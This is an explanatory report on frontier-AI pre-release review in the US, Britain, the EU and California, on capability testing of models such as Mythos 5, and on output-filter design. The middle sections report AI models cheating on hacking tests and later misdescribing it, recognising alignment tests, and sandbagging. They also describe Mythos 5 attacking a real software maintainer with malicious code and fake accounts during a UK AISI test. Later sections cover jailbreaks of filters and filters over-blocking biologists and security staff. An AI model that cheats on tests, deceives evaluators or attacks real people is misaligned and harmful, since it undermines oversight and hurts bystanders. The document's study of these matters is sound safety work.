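Critics reply that the clause accurately describes the order but not what is happening in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do: the government took one company's models off the market, a second company then held back a launch when asked, and officials now help choose who gets early access. Developers can see from these steps that they are expected to cooperate, even without a formal rule. The center also describes how such power could be abused. Under secret criteria, an administration could make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's, or delay one company's model while letting a rival's go ahead.

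Just Security's point doesn't really answer this. A court can strike down a licensing rule that no statute authorizes, but statutes do authorize export controls, and a developer that refused a request under the voluntary framework might face those controls a week later. Whether the system is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and OpenAI's case doesn't show that because OpenAI agreed.

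The evidence is fairly strong for June and July, when two of the leading developers sold their newest models on the government's timetable. It is weaker for the months since August, when outsiders have had little information. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has seen it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces count as one source. People who want less oversight are not the only critics of this opacity. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the "opaque, almost vibes-based system" on officials who had dismissed the risks and so had never hired the experts to assess them.

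Some critics find the review too weak and others find it too strong, and both can be right. Under the framework, the government can't make anyone take part or wait, but it has other powers that could shut down a product overnight, and no published standard governs their use. This is probably worse for developers than a clear rule would be. It also makes the review unreliable for the public, because the protection it offers depends on how hard the officials in charge are willing to press developers.

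The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes to the order that would preserve its goals. On its reading, the order lets the NSA director both set the threshold and decide whether each model meets it, with nobody in a position to catch a mistake. (The order's phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, to each model's status or to both.) The paper therefore proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with the right skills, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for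 trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

Publishing the criteria would achieve the most for the least effort, and would make the political favouritism that critics fear much easier to spot. The assessors would improve the testing and be independent of the developers, but not of the government. They depend on government contracts, many from the department that contains the NSA, so they would find it hard to resist an official who wanted a particular answer.

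### Britain, Europe and California

| | Models covered | Before release | What the public gets | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Closed models above a classified threshold | Optional access for up to 30 days | Very little so far | None in the order; export controls outside it |
| Britain | Leading models whose developers agree | Testing by UK AISI | Selected findings and research | None |
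| European Union | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | The developer's own tests; no approval needed | A summary of the training data | Can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it |
| California | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer's own assessment | A safety framework and a report on each new model | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |

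UK AISI has the longest record of any government tester, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but point out that it depends on the goodwill of the companies. Engineers who trust a tester may share working versions and admit to problems, and they have less reason to involve lawyers. But relying on goodwill also leaves the tester vulnerable to pressure that others put on the developer.

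In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from UK AISI, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog* (Koopman, 2026). It wanted American agencies to examine the models first "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Reuters reported a more practical reason in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which was that officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

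About two weeks later the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had yet commented. The order of testing matters because the two governments' tests differ. The American benchmark measures hacking skill, while UK AISI also attacks the safeguards, so a model that skipped Britain could reach the public without any government having tried to break its safeguards. If the British had to wait for the Americans to finish, they would have less time to test or the launch would be delayed. Testing at the same time avoids both problems, and limiting what the British may share could address the worry about insecure US systems.

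The European Union gives its regulator legal powers but no right to approve a model in advance. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the Commission's code of practice also write a safety report on each such model before launch and send it to the AI Office. If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date only from August 2026, so companies and officials are still learning how they work. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned rules for high-risk uses and did not change this date. Developers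 have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. No state official examines the models, but the attorney general can hold developers to the frameworks they publish.

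Disclosure burdens developers the least, but it can't stop a release. The European approach has no approval step, yet it still puts pressure on developers before launch, since a company that expects a recall and a large fine has good reason to find the problem first. As in the earlier argument from the economics of liability, the threat works on companies that have a lot to lose and that regulators can reach.

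Government review works badly for open-weight models. The European duties cover the riskiest of them, but the Commission can order a withdrawal only after publication, when people already have copies. The American review happens early enough to help but does not cover open-weight models. No British or Californian law fills this gap.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the present mixture with a statute. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that deployed a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Congressional Research Service also points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain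 models before deployment, and to a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing.

Requiring a test is simpler than deciding who can act on a bad result. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional right to overrule the decision. It describes the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

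Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic conceded that the part about state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

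The proposals differ most in who has to go to court. If the government must win in court before it acts, a hostile or careless administration can't shut down a company on a whim, which matters a good deal to a developer that has just had that happen. But it is hard to prove before release that harm is "imminent." A tester can show that a model is able to design a pathogen or break into a power company, but not that a particular person will use it to do so next week. By the time anyone can show that, the model may be public. If the government can act first and leave the developer to challenge the order in court, it can control the danger sooner, but a mistaken order does damage because a few weeks' delay is expensive in this market.

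A statute could let officials hold back a release for a short fixed period, perhaps the 30 days that developers already tolerate, if they gave written reasons and named the test result they relied on. To hold it longer, they would have to persuade a judge, who would hear classified evidence in private, that the model could cause severe harm and that the developer's safeguards would not prevent it. This standard would concern the model's abilities and safeguards, which a reviewer can examine, and would not require anyone to predict an attack. For open-weight models, the judge should also consider that no later order could undo the release.

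## What capability tests before release find and miss

An official who wants to hold back a model, or a judge who reviews that decision, needs evidence of what the model can do, and this usually comes from capability tests. The tester picks a threat, such as a hacker breaking into a company, and builds tasks that a real attacker would have to complete. The developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. The tester then gives the model tools and a usage limit, often counted in tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and runs each task several times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A score means little unless the tester also reports how widely the results varied and how people or earlier models did on the same tasks.

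Claude Mythos 5 makes a good worked example, because Anthropic published UK AISI's findings alongside its own in June 2026.

### Three simulated networks

UK AISI tests how well models can hack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model starts inside the network with a goal, such as stealing certain data or disrupting equipment, and has to link many steps across several machines to reach it. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours.

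| Simulated network | Type | Mythos 5 | Its predecessor, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network with weak security | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | Similar, with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine | Never finished, but reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model | Never finished, but completed slightly more steps on average |
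| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Never finished; reached two of seven industrial milestones | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

The software on these networks recorded alarms, but there were no defenders to act on them. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos 5 can attack small business networks with weak security once it is already inside. A bank whose staff watch for alarms day and night would probably interrupt many such attacks, so six in ten overstates the danger to the bank. The small hospital with the failing server may have nobody watching, which would make the simulation fairly realistic for it.

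Other features of the tests push the scores down. UK AISI thought that higher token limits would probably have improved them, and it tested early checkpoints of the model (versions saved during training) rather than the version Anthropic released. Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error, since a model that finishes six of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor on the industrial network, but UK AISI sensibly drew no strong conclusion from that.

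### Browser exploits and biology

Anthropic's own Firefox test measures only whether a model can turn a browser crash into a working exploit. The company gave each model 50 groups of crashes that an older Claude model had found in Firefox 147, with five attempts per group. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of its 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

The test was easier than a real attack. The models worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, which normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and they didn't have to find the crashes themselves. But all three models had these advantages, so the gap between them is more informative than any single score. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but failed to finish, which would have been a useful warning of what the next models could do. It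 succeeded in only 8.8% of attempts, but if each attempt had that chance independently of the others, 25 attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 90% of the time.

Nobody can run the same sort of test for biological weapons, because it would mean making one. Anthropic instead measured how much the model helped people to plan. In one exercise, each of six biologists with doctorates worked with an expert in using AI, and each pair designed a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. After 16 hours with Mythos 5, two of the three pairs without a specialist had outperformed all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

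Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might replace rare expertise. The result is suggestive, but six pairs is a very small sample. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair used the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

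Results were more mixed in the trials closer to a real weapon. Five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They said it gave moderate to high help with most stages and helped least with obtaining and producing the agent. Experts found critical gaps in every plan. In chemistry, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and found that the model helped significantly.

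Based on this evidence, the company treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make known weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the few experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The company had no way to check before launch whether the model's biological designs would work.

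### Effort, tools and time

A test score measures what the testers got a model to do, and other people may get it to do more. UK AISI plots the number of steps a model completes against the tokens it uses. If the line is still rising when the token budget runs out, the score reflects the budget as much as the model's ability.

Test results depend on the testers' expertise as well as their money. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes scientific knowledge, skill with AI and often repeated attempts, and that performance drops quickly when the user guides them poorly. This makes novices less of a concern, but it also means that a small government team without the right biologists could honestly report that a dangerous model is harmless.

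Sometimes the hardware distorts a test's results. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one. The company discovered that it had been running the test on whatever type of processor was free. When it standardized the hardware and repeated the test, Opus 4.7's average speed-up rose from about 35 times to about 51.

Tests can also overstate a model's capability if it cheats successfully. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to finish a hacking task by breaking its rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI's staff therefore read through the transcripts before publishing a capability result, but they warn that pressure to move quickly could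 make such checks hard to do properly.

Even a perfect test's results can go out of date without a new model. Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. A later checkpoint of the same model finished it in six, and also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The rise from three to six could be luck, but the earlier finding on Cooling Tower no longer holds. UK AISI noted that large jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

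Better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions to retry, can have a similar effect without changing the model. In one exercise, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to design RNA sequences from scratch, then again with eight reports on earlier attempts and a longer time limit. Most of its scores improved. In the expert biology trials, the model had invented citations and lost track of requirements in long sessions, and Anthropic expects better prompting and scaffolding to reduce both problems. Outsiders could therefore fix some of the model's June limitations without Anthropic's help.

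Short reviews make these problems worse. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to see whether it could automate AI research. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, so METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it called its evaluation preliminary and said a more confident one would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Similarly, Anthropic's recent models pass the thresholds on all but one of its own automated AI research tests, so those tests no longer provide evidence that a model falls short of the danger level. A government with 30 days for a review can't count on having time to invent harder tasks, try them out on people and run them on the model.

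### Harms that nobody asked the reviewer to check

CAISI tests for threats to national security and does not test whether a model gives bad advice to a person in crisis. In June, Anthropic found in its own tests that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that some areas of child safety needed work. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, in its Claude app.

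That repair applies only to the app. A firm that builds a counselling service on the same model through the API writes its own instructions, so it would have to find and fix the weakness itself, without any warning from a national security review.

### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, such as by staying within its instructions, rather than how skilled it is.

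The figure is high, but a model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure, and even a model that is sure may not change its behaviour. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way regardless. A model with both would be easy to test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring the effect, using readings of the model's internal activity that linked its awareness to a specific choice it made in 43% of transcripts. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse.

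Capability tests can be informative even when a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that knows a hacking challenge is a test still has to do the hacking, so if it succeeds without cheating, it has the skill. Failures are harder to interpret because the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a UK AISI report from December 2025, says that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of their doing it spontaneously. That finding predates Mythos 5. Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's early use inside the company, although the version without refusal training showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic didn't think this tendency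 changed its conclusions.

Tests of behaviour are much more vulnerable than tests of capability to a model's awareness of being tested, because a model that suspects a test may look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which suppressing this awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding it led to less.

UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone uninvolved in the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it far more often. The researchers therefore could not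 say how much of the improvement was real and how much came from models suspecting a test.

A different suspicion, that its targets are fake, may make a model behave worse because it has less reason to spare them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted delivery in 32%. The results were fabricated, so the test may overstate what the model would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such behaviour seriously, partly because models sometimes think they are in a simulation when they aren't. OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which is real work.

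Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators could then look for awareness that the model doesn't put into words, or suppress that awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A reviewer who can only send the model messages can do neither, so depth of access may matter more than length of review when testing how the newest models behave.

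### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a routine hacking challenge in which models had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. It had switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had given them internet access because real attackers have it. Nobody had explicitly told the models what they must not do online, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

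In 10 of 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations, Cyber Daily reported, citing UK AISI. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real-world harm.

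Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise, but its reasons were poor. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, though many human programmers keep such files.

Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the situation without an internet connection, adding corrections to the model's notes on its earlier work. All 16 corrections together made it plain that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, but Mythos 5 still kept attacking in every run that included them. When the researchers stopped and asked the model, it mostly said that an attack would harm a real person. An explicit instruction not to attack worked far better, though the model ignored it in 3 of 25 runs. Clearer rules would probably have prevented much of what happened in July, and testers should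 always give them, but other safeguards are needed too.

Anthropic's hacking filters might well have blocked the attack if they had been on. Capability testers switch such filters off, so a government laboratory may be running the world's most capable models with fewer protections than any paying customer gets. AISI (2026) rightly concluded that the test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

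UK AISI ended the tests, cut off access to the models, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. It describes these changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work.

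These precautions were necessary, but they make the other problems in this section harder to solve. A model with restricted internet access has fewer tools than a real attacker, so its score may be too low. If testers build an imitation internet, the model has more chances to detect that something is fake. Testers will need to put more resources into realism to keep their results as informative as before.

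### What a clean result means

A government test that finds no dangerous capability in a model shows only that one version of the model, with a given set of tools and a given budget, failed specific tasks in a fixed number of attempts. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that testing before deployment can find some classes of failure but can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex surroundings.

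A test with few attempts can miss a dangerous capability. A model that succeeds at an attack once in every 20 tries has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but a criminal who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A few failures are therefore weak evidence of safety in hacking, where trying again may take little time or money. They are stronger evidence in biology, where each failed attempt can take weeks of work and use up scarce materials.

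It also matters how far the model got before it failed. If it got stuck near the start, despite a large budget and testers who knew the subject, a reader can reasonably conclude that people without unusual skill won't get much dangerous help from that version for the next few months. Mythos 5's results on Doing Life, a network that no model has finished, don't support that conclusion. The model repeatedly came within two steps of the end, so anyone responsible for a similar network should plan on a model finishing it soon.

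## Setting an output filter: design, thresholds and errors

When tests show that a model has a dangerous skill, the developer can still release it behind an output filter, such as the classifiers that screen Fable's traffic. The developer has to define what counts as harmful, train the classifier to recognise it, and choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the product blocks it. This threshold largely determines how many innocent users the filter blocks for each attacker it stops.

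### Building the classifier

Designing a filter starts with a written policy, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The paper describes the method on which Anthropic modelled Fable's filters. The policy lists in ordinary language what the filter should block and allow. The paper's example for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, and allows lists of common medicines, facts about household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The permitted topics need as much care as the forbidden ones, because without them the classifier blocks too many harmless questions. The company writes these rules itself. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that a filter can enforce rules but doesn't settle what they should be.

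The developer then needs many harmful and harmless examples. Anthropic uses a language model without refusal training to write requests for every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes accidental refusals. Software rewords and translates the results so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject however somebody phrases it. Another model invents attacks on the filter, and these also go into the training set. Anthropic adds harmless material from outside contractors to teach the classifier what normal use looks like.

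Anthropic makes the classifier by training an existing language model on these examples until it gives a useful harm score. Responses are harder to score than requests, because the product displays an answer while the model is still writing it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their response classifier to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the product stops the answer, but the user may already have read part of it.

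Before the filter blocks anyone, the developer should run it on live traffic and only record what it would have done. Anthropic did this with its 2026 design for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. Engineers also have to test the connection between the filter and the product. During the 2025 trials, a mistake in that connection let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

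### What the filter reads

A request filter can block a prompt before the model writes anything, and a response filter can catch harmful text whatever the user asked for. Using both works better than using one. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with a request filter added, and 0.5% with both filters.

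A request and its response can each look harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced separate request and response classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which scores the response together with the request that produced it. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the filter needed 50% more computing power.

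The third place to look is inside the model. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*score = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

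Training a probe to work on unfinished conversations takes some care. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless words, after which one turns dangerous. The training label covers the whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the raw score *z* (the total before *σ* converts it) over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. They also weighted each position *t* in the conversation by

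*weight at t = exp(z at t) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all positions*

This makes the most suspicious positions count most in training, and the probe isn't penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score. With both changes, the probe almost matched a separate classifier that uses many thousands of times more compute. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it is better suited to initial screening than to making the final decision.

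### Counting the errors

Three rates describe a filter's performance:

- **True positive rate** = harmful cases flagged ÷ all harmful cases
- **False positive rate** = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases
- **Precision** = harmful cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Lowering the threshold makes a filter catch more harmful outputs but also block more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their request and response classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was no more than half a percentage point of extra refusals on a collection of real multi-turn chats.

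Precision also depends on how common harmful use is, so even an accurate filter often has low precision when harmful use is rare. Suppose a product handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The filter catches 99 harmful sessions but also blocks about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 flagged sessions is harmful.

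A second stage can re-examine whatever the first one flags. The table assumes that it never clears a harmful session by mistake.

| Design | Harmful sessions caught | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 99 | 1 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Second stage clears 90% of false alarms | 99 | 1 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Second stage clears 99% of false alarms | 99 | 1 | About 500 | 17% |

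That assumption is optimistic. If the second stage wrongly cleared 5% of the harmful sessions it examined, the filter would catch about 94 and miss six instead of one. The second stage also can't catch harmful sessions that the first stage let through. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging sessions, since a false alarm there uses only a little computing time.

Whether 50,000 blocked sessions is too many depends on what the filter prevents. In the one-stage case, the company interrupts about 500 innocent users to stop one harmful session. Suppose missing a harmful session is *R* times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking then makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above *1 ÷ (1 + R)*. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the company should block a session with even a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful. For help causing an epidemic, *R* could be far higher.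 For a simple hacking tool that people can get from an open model anyway, *R* may be quite low, and blocking at such a small chance of harm would be hard to defend.

Low precision also limits what a company can fairly do with a flag. If one flag in 500 is correct, the company can reasonably send the user to a weaker model, but it should not close an account or call the police on that evidence alone.

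Nobody knows these rates exactly, because live traffic arrives without labels. A company can measure the share of traffic its filter flags, which is close to the false positive rate because nearly all use is harmless, but it can't count the harm that the filter missed. To check Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, Anthropic sampled vulnerability-finding traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. This is a sensible way to look for false alarms, but the sample may leave out harmful conversations that the probes missed. Anthropic measured the true positive rate on a separate set of harmful examples. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on that set, so it is now too easy to reveal much about where the filter fails.

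Averages can also hide errors that mainly affect one group. BlueDot cites a study that found the Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments, was significantly more likely to rate text as toxic if it was in German. A developer that tests a filter mostly in English could miss a problem like this.

### From the 2025 classifiers to Fable 5

Anthropic's first prototype was very hard to break, but it refused about 44% of traffic on the company's app, too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version against chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, where a filter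 for chemical weapons would be expected to make most of its mistakes.

The 2026 paper compares four designs, including a version of the old one:

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
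| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The biggest improvement is in cost. If the old design still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own test of the older design gave 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The security gain is also uncertain. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design, and at the old rate they would have found about four, so luck could explain some of the difference.

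In the final design, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Combining them helps because the probe and classifier make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other.

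Fable 5's hacking filter follows the same plan, according to Anthropic. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and a language-model classifier examines whatever the probe flags. The decision to block depends on both. Anthropic started with harmful hacking conversations, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, since these make widespread abuse possible. When the hospital administrator asks about the failing server, the probe scores the conversation first. The classifier, which needs more computation, runs only if something in the request, the error file or the answer raises that score enough.

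OpenAI's 2025 systems also had two stages. As Cunningham and colleagues describe them, a fast classifier checked whether the content concerned a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which used more compute, ran only if it did. In Anthropic's 2026 paper, the first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A subject check is easier to define and test, but it sends even biology homework to the second stage, and it could miss a dangerous request that doesn't look like biology. The two approaches may have become more similar since then. In June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's probe escalates traffic it flags as "suspicious", but in September it wrote that Fable 5.1's probe escalates anything "cyber related".

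### The safety margin

Anthropic intentionally made Fable's blocks broad, so they also stop some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin helps the filter catch more harmful requests that look mild. It also means that a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly may unlock only harmless work inside the margin. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as this minor kind. That is partly the company's judgement of its own product, although it also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

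The filter's interruptions fall mostly on people whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. In a product with 10 million sessions, that could still mean nearly 500,000 interruptions. A virologist might be interrupted all day and a novelist not at all.

Biologists were the worst affected, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the biology constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results and students asking about cells benefited most. Professional researchers gained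 much less because the filter still redirects queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Security workers had similar trouble. CSO, a trade publication, reported that during early testing the filter rerouted routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. This was one person's first impression, but it is consistent with a filter that reacts more to a request's subject than to its danger. After Amazon researchers found a way past the filter in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

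The filter has become less intrusive since then. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool that the hacking safeguards would interrupt them about 60% less per session. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

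Blocked requests can fall because the company raised the threshold or narrowed the policy, even if the classifier hasn't improved. Part of September's drop came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. Anthropic still blocked it from writing exploits, doing penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and finding flaws in compiled programs. Treating source code differently from compiled programs was reasonable, since defenders usually have their own source code and attackers more often lack it. But blocking the same request could be correct in August and a false positive in September, so the two months' error rates aren't directly comparable.

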